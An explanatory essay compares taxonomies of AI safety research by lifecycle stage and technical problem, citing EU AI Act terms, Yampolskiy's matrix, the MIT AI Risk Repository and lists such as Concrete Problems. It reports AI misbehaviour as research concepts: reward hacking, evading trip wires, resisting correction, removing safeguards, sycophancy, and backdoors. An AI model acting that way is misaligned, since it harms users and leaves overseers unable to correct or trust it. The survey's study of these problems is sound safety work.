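# Taxonomies of AI safety research and the division between pre-deployment and post-deployment work

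## Stages of an AI system's life and ways to sort research

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence can cause harm and what developers, users and governments can do about it. The work ranges from the mathematics of training to surveys of chatbot users, and researchers have proposed taxonomies to organize it. A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for placing each item in one or more of them. Some AI safety taxonomies sort risks, others sort technical problems, and several sort research by the stage of an AI system's life that it addresses. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted research by stage in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* and argued that leading AI companies concentrate their research on systems before release and neglect systems in everyday use. Checking that claim requires deciding when use begins, which researchers define differently.

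### From data to withdrawal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, divides the life of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. These systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. They then pre-train a model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

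Post-training refines the base model. Developers may train it further on a chosen set of examples (supervised fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's judgements or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do, is not one of the six stages. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, and they sometimes give outside auditors access before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Some test questions have leaked into the training data, many tests cover only narrow tasks, and models now distinguish tests from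 real use more often.

The next stage is system integration, in which developers combine a model (the trained program) with an interface, filters, tools and other parts to form a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A finding about a model may not hold for a system built on it, because a filter can block an answer the model would have given, and a tool can let the model do something it could not do alone.

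Deployment means making the system available for real use, and the first users are often the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available for use within the company that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Other models may never be released publicly, but staff can still use them for legal work or personnel matters, or to help design the next model. GPT-4's six months count as pre-deployment if deployment means public availability, but as post-deployment if it means any real use. Outsiders know particularly little about internal use, so the choice of definition also affects how much of the post-deployment period they can study.

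After deployment, developers collect feedback, track performance and update the system. They can update it without repeating pre-training, often by fine-tuning the model further or connecting it to databases of recent facts. Millions of people may therefore be using one version while its successor is still in training and a third is being tested, so "before deployment" applies to a version of a product and only loosely to the product itself.

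The six stages end with monitoring and updates, but systems also go out of service. *Article 3* of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines two ways to remove a system. Withdrawal keeps a system that is already in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means returning a system that users already have to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. Whether a developer can do either depends on how it released the system.

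### Routes of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmatic, downloadable and fully open. Comparing three routes is enough to show most of what matters for research on systems in use.

A developer that offers its own application, such as a chatbot on a website, runs the model on computers it controls. It can record prompts and outputs, and it can change the model, the filters or the interface for all users at once. An outsider who tests the application tests the model, filters and interface together. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that an interface can hide the layers around a model, so that content filters distort a user's impression of the model itself.

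The second route is an application programming interface, or API, through which another company's software sends requests to the model and receives its answers. The developer still hosts the model and can correct it or cut off access, but the other company controls the product, including its instructions, interface and added safeguards. That product may lack much of the fine-tuning and many of the guardrails in the developer's own application, and Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well other companies add their own. They also noted that Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to analyse conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered people who used Anthropic's application but not business customers on the API. A study of "real-world use" based on a developer's records can therefore miss a large part of that use. Some developers also let API customers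 fine-tune a model, so those customers run a version that differs from the one the developer tested.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer see most of how the model is used. Anyone can download the weights, run them on a private machine and alter them, for instance by training away the model's refusals. Solaiman and colleagues describe locally hosted models as hard or impossible to monitor. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but saved copies remain. Open weights also help research, because outsiders can examine the model directly and keep a fixed version that nobody changes halfway through a study.

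Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight graphics processors even in a compressed format. At about $25,000 each, eight processors come to about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Many people will therefore use such a model through a company that hosts it, and that company, rather than the developer, will have any usage records.

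The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "model release" as giving others access to the base model, by download or through an API, and "system deployment" as making a model available for real use with its tools and interfaces. Under these definitions, a developer can release a model without deploying a system. Deployment then happens later, when somebody else builds a product with the model.

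### "Placing on the market" and "putting into service"

The AI Act uses two terms to define when duties begin. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available on the Union market for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a purely personal activity. If a hospital uses a diagnostic system, the hospital is the deployer and the company that developed and sold the system is the provider.

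The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the rules for models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, which explains these guidelines, a provider can place a model on the market through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application that contains it. Internal use also counts if it is essential for a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

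It is an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment in general, and Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides. In favour of coverage, "putting into service" expressly includes supply for the provider's own use, and the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external systems. Against it, "putting into service" applies only to systems, while a bare model comes under the Act when someone places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and a separate article exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo replies that companies seldom use a bare model internally, because a model needs tools and permissions to be useful, and adding these makes it part of a system.

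The "own use" argument is the stronger part of this case. Pistillo also considers reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover a company's own staff, but doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the words. The resulting proposal is that the Act applies once a system is deployed internally, unless the system exists only for scientific research, and does not cover testing before that point.

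The legal line between pre-deployment and post-deployment can lie far from the everyday one. The Act allows temporary testing in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory, and under set conditions this does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service. A system can therefore have real users and still legally be at a stage before deployment. Updates pose the opposite difficulty. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or changes the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. For general-purpose models, the Commission uses a cruder measure. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

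### What a taxonomy of research does

Legal definitions assign duties to companies, whereas taxonomies of research are most often used to set priorities. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what became the *Singapore Consensus* (2025). It groups technical research on AI safety into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. Funders can use such a list to compare where their money goes with where they think it should go. Taxonomies can also help find gaps in research. Strauss and colleagues, for example, sorted papers from companies and universities and looked for subjects with few papers. Both uses depend on choices that the compilers make before they count anything.

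A classification scheme can allow each paper one label or several. Strauss and colleagues put each safety paper into one of eight categories. This single-label method gives shares that add up to 100 per cent, but it hides mixed work. Suppose that, of 100 papers, 60 deal only with training, 10 only with systems in use, and 30 with both. If the rule assigns each mixed paper to training because most of its pages are about training, the count is 90 training papers to 10 on systems in use, a ratio of nine to one. If mixed papers carry both labels, the count is 90 to 40, a ratio of little more than two to one.

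Compilers must also choose whether to fix their categories in advance, from a theory or an earlier framework, or to read the papers first and group what they find. The *Singapore Consensus*, for example, took its three areas from defence in depth, the engineering principle of layering safeguards so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster. Categories drawn from the papers will fit the existing literature more closely, but they will omit any subject that nobody has written about, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for neglected subjects. A list fixed in advance can show such a gap as an empty category, provided that the compilers thought of the subject.

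Studies also differ in what they count as "safety" research. Strauss and colleagues include technical and policy research on safety and reliability over the whole life of a product. They contrast this with an earlier count by Delaney and colleagues, which covered only technical research before deployment. The *Singapore Consensus* includes monitoring after deployment but excludes policy research. Widening the scope to include studies of bias or false medical advice, for example, can change the balance between stages even if the research being done stays the same. A count limited to work before deployment cannot show that work after deployment is scarce.

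### Three meanings of a stage label

Pre-deployment research is safety research on an AI system before anyone puts it to use, such as work on training methods and laboratory tests. Post-deployment research is safety research on a system in use, such as live monitoring or studies of usage records, users and incidents. A stage label on a paper can be ambiguous, because it can refer to when a harm arises, when a safeguard acts or where the evidence comes from.

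The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) groups safeguards by the stage at which they act, and recommends combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in the monitoring that follows. A safeguard can act long before the harm it is meant to prevent. For open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. The data is filtered before training begins, but the harm would come after release, from someone who has downloaded the weights.

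Even the stage a safeguard belongs to can depend on what one counts as the system. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter does the same thing however it is classified, but it is a control placed around the system if the system is the language model alone, and building it is part of development if the system includes the filter. (The area numbers printed with the example are each one too low for this reading, but no other reading fits the surrounding explanation.)

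Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, shows how the three meanings can refer to different stages. It can form in post-training if the people who judge answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, because reinforcement learning then rewards agreement and the model learns to agree even when the user is wrong. The harm comes later, when somebody acts on a mistaken belief that the system has confirmed, for example about an illness or an investment. A developer could intervene at several points, by changing how it rewards answers, adding instructions when it builds the system, or watching conversations and updating the model.

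The evidence can come from the laboratory or from real use. A researcher can write questions that contain a false opinion and count how often the model gives in, with no real user involved. Another can search conversation records for the same behaviour, or ask users what they did with the advice. One paper might therefore use laboratory evidence to study a cause in training and a harm in use, but a taxonomy with a single column for "stage" can record only one of the three.

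Access to data also affects the choice. Strauss and colleagues observe that independent researchers have to rely largely on public tests of models, scattered incident databases, and chat records that are old or too heavily aggregated. An academic who wants to study sycophancy in use but cannot get the records may well run a laboratory test on the released model instead. A classifier that sorts papers by their evidence would label this one pre-deployment research, even though the system was already in use and the paper concerned harm to its users.

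## Sorting risks by when they arise: Yampolskiy's matrix and the MIT AI Risk Repository

Some taxonomies apply stage labels to AI risks rather than to research on those risks. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) offered what he believed was the first systematic classification of the ways an AI system can become dangerous. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere later used it as the starting point for a database that now holds more than 1,700 risks. Most of the risks they could classify arise after deployment. Whether this means that most safety research should deal with systems in use depends on what the coders recorded.

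### Two stages and four causes

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted risks by whether a system becomes dangerous before or after deployment and by what makes it dangerous. Three of his four causes lie outside the system: people's deliberate actions, people's mistakes, and the system's environment. The fourth, which he labelled "independently", is the system itself, which may modify its own program. Two stages and four causes give eight cells, shown here with some of his examples.

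| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a cyber weapon; a saboteur alters the code or supplies unsafe training data | Hackers take over a safe system; a user orders it to do something illegal |
| By mistake | Developers leave a bug in the code or give the system goals that conflict with human values | An undetected bug causes harm; the system misinterprets a command |
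| Environment | Researchers obtain a complete program from an unknown source, such as an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | A self-improving system of superhuman ability removes the safeguards its designers added |

The examples range from ordinary sabotage to messages from space. Yampolskiy put no probabilities on them, but he called deliberately dangerous design the most important problem in AI safety. It is the hardest type to defend against because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault. He thought most safety work at the time was about poor design instead.

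Yampolskiy acknowledged that problems can enter a system at both stages and that most of those he listed would fit several cells, so he put each one where he thought it most likely to occur. He called the difference between the stages "very blurry" for self-improving systems. Such a system keeps rewriting itself after release, so its development has no obvious end. He suggested drawing the line where the system reaches at least human-level intelligence, and the last row of the matrix uses that division.

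The "by mistake" row has a problem that Yampolskiy did not discuss. Its post-deployment cell includes bugs, design mistakes and misaligned goals that nobody noticed before release. These faults existed during development, so if risks are sorted by when the system became dangerous, they belong in the pre-deployment column, even though the harm comes later. The cosmic ray is different because it creates a new fault after release. The post-deployment column therefore mixes new faults with old ones discovered late. This matters little in a list of examples, but it matters a good deal when someone counts the risks in each column.

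### How the repository grew to 1,725 risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from documents that had already classified risks. In April 2024 the reviewers searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. Together with citation searches and suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records. A machine-learning tool ranked the records by likely relevance, and the reviewers screened 7,945 of them, stopping when the ranking no longer turned up anything useful. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They excluded frameworks that covered a single sector, location or type of risk, and anything not in English.

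The first version came out in August 2024 with about 770 risks from those 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The team then added 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025, mostly on the recommendation of other researchers. Slattery and colleagues count 1,725 risks in the resulting 74 frameworks. The update also gives rounded numbers of new risks for each version, but these add up to about 1,870, so Slattery and colleagues' total is safer to use.

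A "risk" in this database is a category or subcategory in a framework, so the same danger can appear many times. For example, the database includes three successive taxonomies by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, as well as Yampolskiy's own paper. A framework that divides misuse into ten kinds also adds more entries than one that treats misuse as a single category. The totals measure how often authors have listed a type of risk and how finely they have divided it.

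To classify the entries by cause, the team took Yampolskiy's matrix, tried it on a sample of risks, changed the categories where it did not fit, and repeated this over three rounds. The result, the Causal Taxonomy, has three variables:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action.
- Intent: whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
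- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each variable also has an "other" category. Every risk gets exactly one value for each variable, so this is a single-label classification on three separate questions. Yampolskiy's four causes have become two variables, entity and intent, and "environment" no longer has a category of its own. (A second classification, the Domain Taxonomy, sorts the same risks by the harm they involve into seven domains and 24 subdomains.)

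Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so the MIT AI Risk Repository defines it as use of a product by end users, not just its developers. Under this definition, internal deployment counts as pre-deployment.

A risk that spans both stages goes into "other". The team's example is the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need for both training and everyday operation. But "other" also includes risks for which the source gives no clear time, such as an entry that reads only "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift". A quarter of the coded risks are in this category, and the published shares do not separate the two groups.

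One person coded each risk and discussed doubtful cases with the team. Coders followed the wording of the source and tried not to infer what its authors meant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether independent users would put the same risks in the same categories, which is a real gap because timing is hard to classify.

### What the timing shares measure

The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause. Most of the other entries contained too little information or did not describe a risk. Of the coded risks, 13 per cent (about 190) are pre-deployment, 62 per cent (about 920) are post-deployment and 25 per cent (about 370) are "other". The percentages were the same in an earlier edition, which was based on 65 frameworks and 1,612 risks.

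The post-deployment share is nearly five times the pre-deployment share, but that ratio depends on the rule for mixed cases. If every "other" risk spanned both stages and coders could have given it both labels, 38 per cent of risks would carry a pre-deployment label and 87 per cent a post-deployment label, a ratio of little more than two to one. The true ratio lies between these two, so post-deployment risks are the larger group.

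The ratio also varies greatly with the type of harm.

| Subdomain | Before deployment | After deployment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 5% | 84% | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 16% | 61% | 23% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 10% | 45% | 45% |
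| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 18% | 33% | 48% |
| Competitive dynamics | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Governance failure | 40% | 28% | 33% |

Fraud requires someone with access to a working system, so there is little doubt that it happens after deployment. The timing is less clear for misalignment, in which an AI pursues its own goals. Nearly half of the misalignment entries are labelled "other", and no single stage has a majority. Governance failure is the only one of the 24 subdomains in which pre-deployment is the most common label. The overall figure of 62 per cent is therefore partly a result of how many entries the frameworks devote to misuse, almost all of which happens after release.

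The repository can also be used to check how widely other authors share Yampolskiy's main worry, deliberately dangerous design. This corresponds most closely to risks that humans cause intentionally before deployment, which made up 2 per cent of all coded risks in the 65-framework edition. Risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment made up 18 per cent, the largest combination in the table. Most frameworks therefore list malice by people who use AI systems, but seldom by those who build them. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that a rarely listed risk may still be the most serious.

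Slattery and colleagues say that the right balance between stages would depend on how frequent and severe the risks are, and the repository records neither. They still warn that too much attention to post-deployment risks could hide threats that arise during development. I would give that warning only modest weight as an interpretation of the counts.

In the 65-framework edition, 39 documents included at least one pre-deployment risk and 59 included at least one post-deployment risk. Most documents therefore covered the earlier stage, even if they listed fewer risks there.

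### Why incident reports come from systems in use

The imbalance is far greater among reported harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same taxonomies to reports in the AI Incident Database and labels only 2 per cent of those incidents as pre-deployment.

Much of this probably follows from how incidents come to be reported. Something has to go wrong, and usually somebody outside the developer has to notice it and connect it with an AI system. A chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice meets all these conditions. A model that gives the same advice to a tester inside the company meets only the first, and if the developer corrects the fault before release, the database may never record it. A fault that the tester misses can surface months later and be recorded as a post-deployment incident.

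The mix of incidents supports the same conclusion. Malicious actors account for 35 per cent of incidents in the full dataset and 57 per cent of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Criminals generally need access to a system to use it in these ways. Some harms do occur before release, for instance when a model under test damages a computer outside the laboratory, but the public relies largely on developers to disclose them, so the 2 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often things go wrong in development.

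### More than two stages

A single post-deployment category includes both individual scams and the gradual loss of an occupation. *My model of how different AI risks fit together*, a post from the newsletter Unfolding Atlas that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates them by dividing risks into three stages. Training produces misalignment, in which a system's goals or methods are bad for people. Deployment brings misuse for purposes such as weapons, propaganda or surveillance. Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy and public institutions, brings systemic risks.

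The post introduces each new stage by assuming that the previous problem has been solved. Even if developers can train systems that reliably do what people want, someone may still want to use them to do harm. Even if safeguards also stop the worst misuse, companies may hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, until whole industries run too fast for people to supervise. Armies may also automate their responses until a conflict escalates before anyone can intervene. This could happen without any system malfunctioning or any user being malicious. Competitive pressure makes all three kinds of risk more likely, for example by shortening the tests before release.

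This addition is useful because work on misuse and work on economic dependence have little in common except when the risks arise. The author admits that the model is too linear. Catastrophic misuse could come before catastrophic misalignment if weaker systems are enough to cause it, several kinds of risk could arise together, and a misaligned system might do the same damage as a malicious person.

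The post also assigns misalignment to training, because that is when a system gets its goals. The repository's coders put only 18 per cent of misalignment risks before deployment. The two schemes may still agree about how misalignment works, since the post classifies a risk by the stage where it originates, while the coders used the stage where the source said it occurs.

*Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI safety risks, also sorts risks by the stage where they originate, which can be development, deployment or usage. Gaps in a training dataset belong to development, a mismatch between a system's outputs and local social and economic conditions belongs to deployment, and overreliance belongs to usage. Deployment here means putting a system into a particular setting, and usage means what people then do with it. A system that performs well in one country may fail when an organisation introduces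 it in another, even if nobody misuses it and the model has not changed.

### From the timing of a risk to the timing of research

The best time to work on many of the risks in the repository is not when they occur. The repository's 62 per cent figure, even combined with the claim by Strauss and colleagues that companies concentrate on research before release, therefore does not show that research is being done at the wrong stage.

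Coders put 84 per cent of toxic content risks after deployment, since a user has to see the content before it can do harm. Yet the repository's description of the subdomain traces the problem to training on vast amounts of internet text, from which models learn to reproduce harmful speech. A developer can filter that text or train the model to refuse before deployment, or block its outputs afterwards. Similarly, coders put 61 per cent of discrimination risks after deployment, but the description points to stereotypes that people build into the data and the design.

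Some risks may be impossible to fix after deployment. Yampolskiy listed the failure to make a system cooperate with its maintainers after release as a design mistake. The harm would come when the maintainers found some other fault and the system resisted their attempt to correct it. By then it might be too late to add the missing cooperation, because the system would resist that change too. A coder could reasonably label the harm post-deployment, but research on how to prevent it has to be done before deployment.

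Counting risks by when they arise can give a different result from counting them by when they are best prevented. Of 100 coded risks, suppose 62 are post-deployment, 13 pre-deployment and 25 "other". If half of the 62 were best prevented before release, pre-deployment work would be the better remedy for 44 risks and post-deployment work for 31, leaving aside the 25 coded "other". The half is an assumption, and the repository has no data from which to estimate the real share. Even with the correct share, this count would give a rude answer the same weight as a biological weapon.

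Training may still not be the right place to deal with most harms that arise in use. When a swindler asks a model to write a polite request for payment, the request may contain no sign of fraud, and a bank or developer that watches for patterns across many accounts may be better placed to detect it. Overreliance is even harder to deal with because it develops over weeks or months of use. The remedy might be a change in training, but someone would first have to study the people who rely on the system to learn what to change.

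## Sorting research by technical problem, and the sociotechnical replies

Researchers cannot tell from the timing of a harm which fault they need to fix to prevent it. Four lists published between 2016 and 2023 sorted AI safety by technical problem rather than by timing. They gave the field much of its vocabulary, and later schemes drew on them, including the *Singapore Consensus* and the one Delaney, Guest and Williams used in 2024 to classify company papers. All four lists cover systems in operation, mostly as a technical problem of detecting and correcting faults. Critics replied that many real failures come from how people and organisations handle a system, for which the lists have few categories.

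### Where an accident begins

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems that machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They dealt only with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and sorted them by "where in the process things went wrong". The designer may choose the wrong objective, which is the formula that scores a system's results during training. The designer may also have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, or the system may learn badly from poor or insufficient data. They illustrated these problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

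| What went wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects: the system damages things that its objective ignores | Knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking: the system scores well without doing what the designer meant | Switches off its cameras so that it sees no mess |
| Objective too costly to check | Scalable oversight: people can judge only a small part of what the system does | Has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but can seldom ask the owner |
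| Poor learning | Safe exploration: the system does damage while trying things out | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Poor learning | Distributional shift: conditions differ from those in training | Uses methods from the office on a factory floor |

Most of the proposed remedies change the objective or the training. To discourage side effects, for example, a designer could penalise the robot for changing its environment. If the penalty depends on how far the present state is from the starting state, the robot will also resist changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the present state with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

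The list does include some work on running systems. One proposal is the trip wire, a weakness that designers deliberately leave in a system and monitor. If the system exploits the weakness, they know it is trying to cheat its reward and can stop it immediately. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

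Distributional shift has more to do with use, because it concerns how a system performs on inputs that its developers did not train it on. Amodei and colleagues call the distribution of the training data p₀ and the distribution in use p\*. Developers usually have many training examples with correct answers, but few or none from use. If the relation between an input x and its correct answer y is the same in both settings, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), they can estimate performance in use by weighting each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x).

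Suppose 90 per cent of a speech system's training recordings are clean and 10 per cent are noisy, but users supply equal numbers of each. If the system gets 2 per cent of words wrong in clean recordings and 20 per cent in noisy ones, its error rate on the training mix is 3.8 per cent. Weighting clean recordings by 0.5/0.9 (about 0.56) and noisy ones by 0.5/0.1 (5) to match the users' mix gives an estimated error rate in use of 11 per cent.

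Nobody can test the assumption behind this method without correct answers from real use, so errors in the estimate may go unnoticed. Amodei and colleagues therefore also wanted methods that estimate a system's errors from unlabelled data, and systems that ask a person or act cautiously when an input is unfamiliar. These methods are meant for systems in use, but researchers can develop them almost entirely in the laboratory. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a speech system on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence remained accurate on noisy and accented speech.

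Amodei and colleagues emphasized design because they expected that correcting faults as they arose would work less well for agents with more complicated rewards that act over longer periods. They thought developers could often take this approach with fairly simple systems. For instance, an advertising system with a broken feedback loop loses some revenue until somebody replaces it. Amodei and colleagues also supported work on the related problems of privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, but did not include them among the five.

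### Specification, robustness and assurance

*Concrete Problems* soon led to tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presented small simulated environments for several problems, including side effects, reward hacking, distributional shift and safe exploration. The two learning algorithms tested became good at earning the visible reward but failed on the paper's "specification problems", where that reward differs from what the designer wants. This was expected because neither algorithm had a mechanism for dealing with the difference.

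Pedro Ortega, who had worked on the gridworlds, and Vishal Maini made specification one of three broad categories in the first post on the safety research blog of DeepMind, the AI company. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, quoted their view that the three cover enough ground to sort both ongoing and future research. The categories correspond to three tasks:

- Specification means making a system's objective match what people really want. Side effects and reward hacking belong here.
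- Robustness means keeping a system within safe limits when conditions change or somebody attacks it. Distributional shift and safe exploration belong here.
- Assurance means being able to understand and control a system while it operates.

Assurance has two parts, monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means inspecting a system to explain or predict its behaviour, for instance with interpretability tools, which help people see how a model reaches its outputs. Enforcement covers mechanisms that restrict or stop the system, such as an off switch it will not resist. A trip wire needs both, because someone has to notice that the system has set it off and then be able to intervene.

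The 2016 list scattered such tools among its remedies, whereas this scheme made control during operation one of its main categories. The scheme still deals with the equipment for control, and has no category for whether operators understand what a monitor shows them or whether their employer gives them time to look. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adopted the same three categories. It acknowledged that its brief leaves out how to fit AI systems into existing networks and how to train operators to work with them, and called both worthy of attention.

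### Monitoring and systemic safety

Five years after *Concrete Problems*, two of its authors helped write a longer, revised list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divides machine-learning (ML) safety into four areas and uses the example of a wet floor to explain how they differ. The paper describes risk as the product of how common a hazard is, how much people are exposed to it and how badly it affects them. A fan reduces the hazard by drying the floor, a warning sign reduces exposure by keeping people away, and a young adult is less likely than an elderly person to be badly hurt by a fall.

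- Robustness makes a system less vulnerable, as youth does for the person who falls. A self-driving car should cope with a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
- Monitoring reduces exposure, like the warning sign. An operator who learns that an input is unusual can take over.
- Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. A recommender system should serve its users' wellbeing, which clicks and viewing time measure poorly.
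- Systemic safety reduces hazards in the surroundings, like the fan. ML tools could find and repair insecure software on which an AI system depends.

Monitoring starts with anomaly detection, which warns operators about unusual events and possible new kinds of misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the care it requires with that needed to run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. A detector has to catch most hazards without producing so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones in a million. Staff will then have to check roughly 100 false alarms for every real case.

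Operators also need to know when to trust a model's answers. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated model forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted models to report honestly what they know, because a fluent but invented explanation misleads the person monitoring the model.

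The last part of monitoring is the search for hidden functions. An attacker might train a face-recognition system to open a door for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Other hidden functions are accidental, and developers may learn of them only after release. Users of one image generator discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures much better. Developers should look for both kinds before they deploy a model, so much of what Hendrycks and colleagues call monitoring is pre-deployment research. Counting the whole category as research on deployed systems would overstate how much of that research exists.

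*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 list as wider than the 2016 one because it includes monitoring and "systemic effects". The list is wider, but the work it proposes under systemic safety is narrower than the term suggests. The two examples are ML for cyberdefence and ML that helps political leaders and military commanders forecast events and make decisions in a crisis. Both use AI to make the surroundings of AI systems safer, and neither measures how existing systems affect workers, schools or elections. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged the limits of technical solutions and said that policy work would be essential, but they were writing for ML researchers.

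A table in their appendix lists eight of the 12 problems as reducing "operational risks", which are threats to an organisation's ability to run a system safely. It also gives all three monitoring problems the highest of three ratings for importance. The authors call these ratings a rough sketch, but the table counts against the idea that technical researchers ignored the operation of systems in use.

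### Forward and backward alignment

*AI Alignment* (Ji et al., 2023) surveys work on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It names four objectives, abbreviated as RICE: robustness (the system works reliably in varied conditions), interpretability (people can inspect its reasoning), controllability (people can direct and stop it) and ethicality (it respects moral norms).

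The survey divides methods into forward alignment, which trains a system to be aligned, and backward alignment, which checks and governs it. Forward alignment includes learning from feedback, such as people's ratings of answers, and learning under distribution shift, such as training on varied or hostile inputs so that good behaviour carries over to new conditions. Backward alignment includes assurance and governance. Assurance gathers evidence about whether a system is aligned, for example through red-team exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Governance covers the rules that companies, governments and others apply to a system's development and use, such as licensing rules.

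Forward and backward alignment form a cycle. Developers train a system, assurance and governance reveal where it falls short, and the findings become requirements for the next round of training. Work on a running system fits into this cycle because an incident in use can lead to a new requirement, just as a laboratory test can. However, backward alignment is broader than post-deployment research, since it includes a red-team exercise a month before release as well as an audit a year afterwards.

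Later papers interpret the distinction differently. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) divides the two by time, placing forward alignment before deployment and backward alignment during or after it. It also defines backward alignment as changing a trained model's parameters, although audits and laws change no parameters. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) associates backward alignment with "passive evaluation" and proposes to turn it into engineering by keeping what a system should value in a separate component that people can inspect and reuse. An audit before release would count as backward alignment for Ji and colleagues, but not under the 2025 definition, so anyone using these labels to count research by stage needs to specify which definition they are using.

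### The 2016 list tested on real failures

Most of the examples above, including the robot and the wet floor, are inventions or analogies. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems from 2016 with real cases. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists their paper as a 2020 workshop paper, so they made their criticism before Hendrycks and colleagues added systemic safety to the technical agenda.

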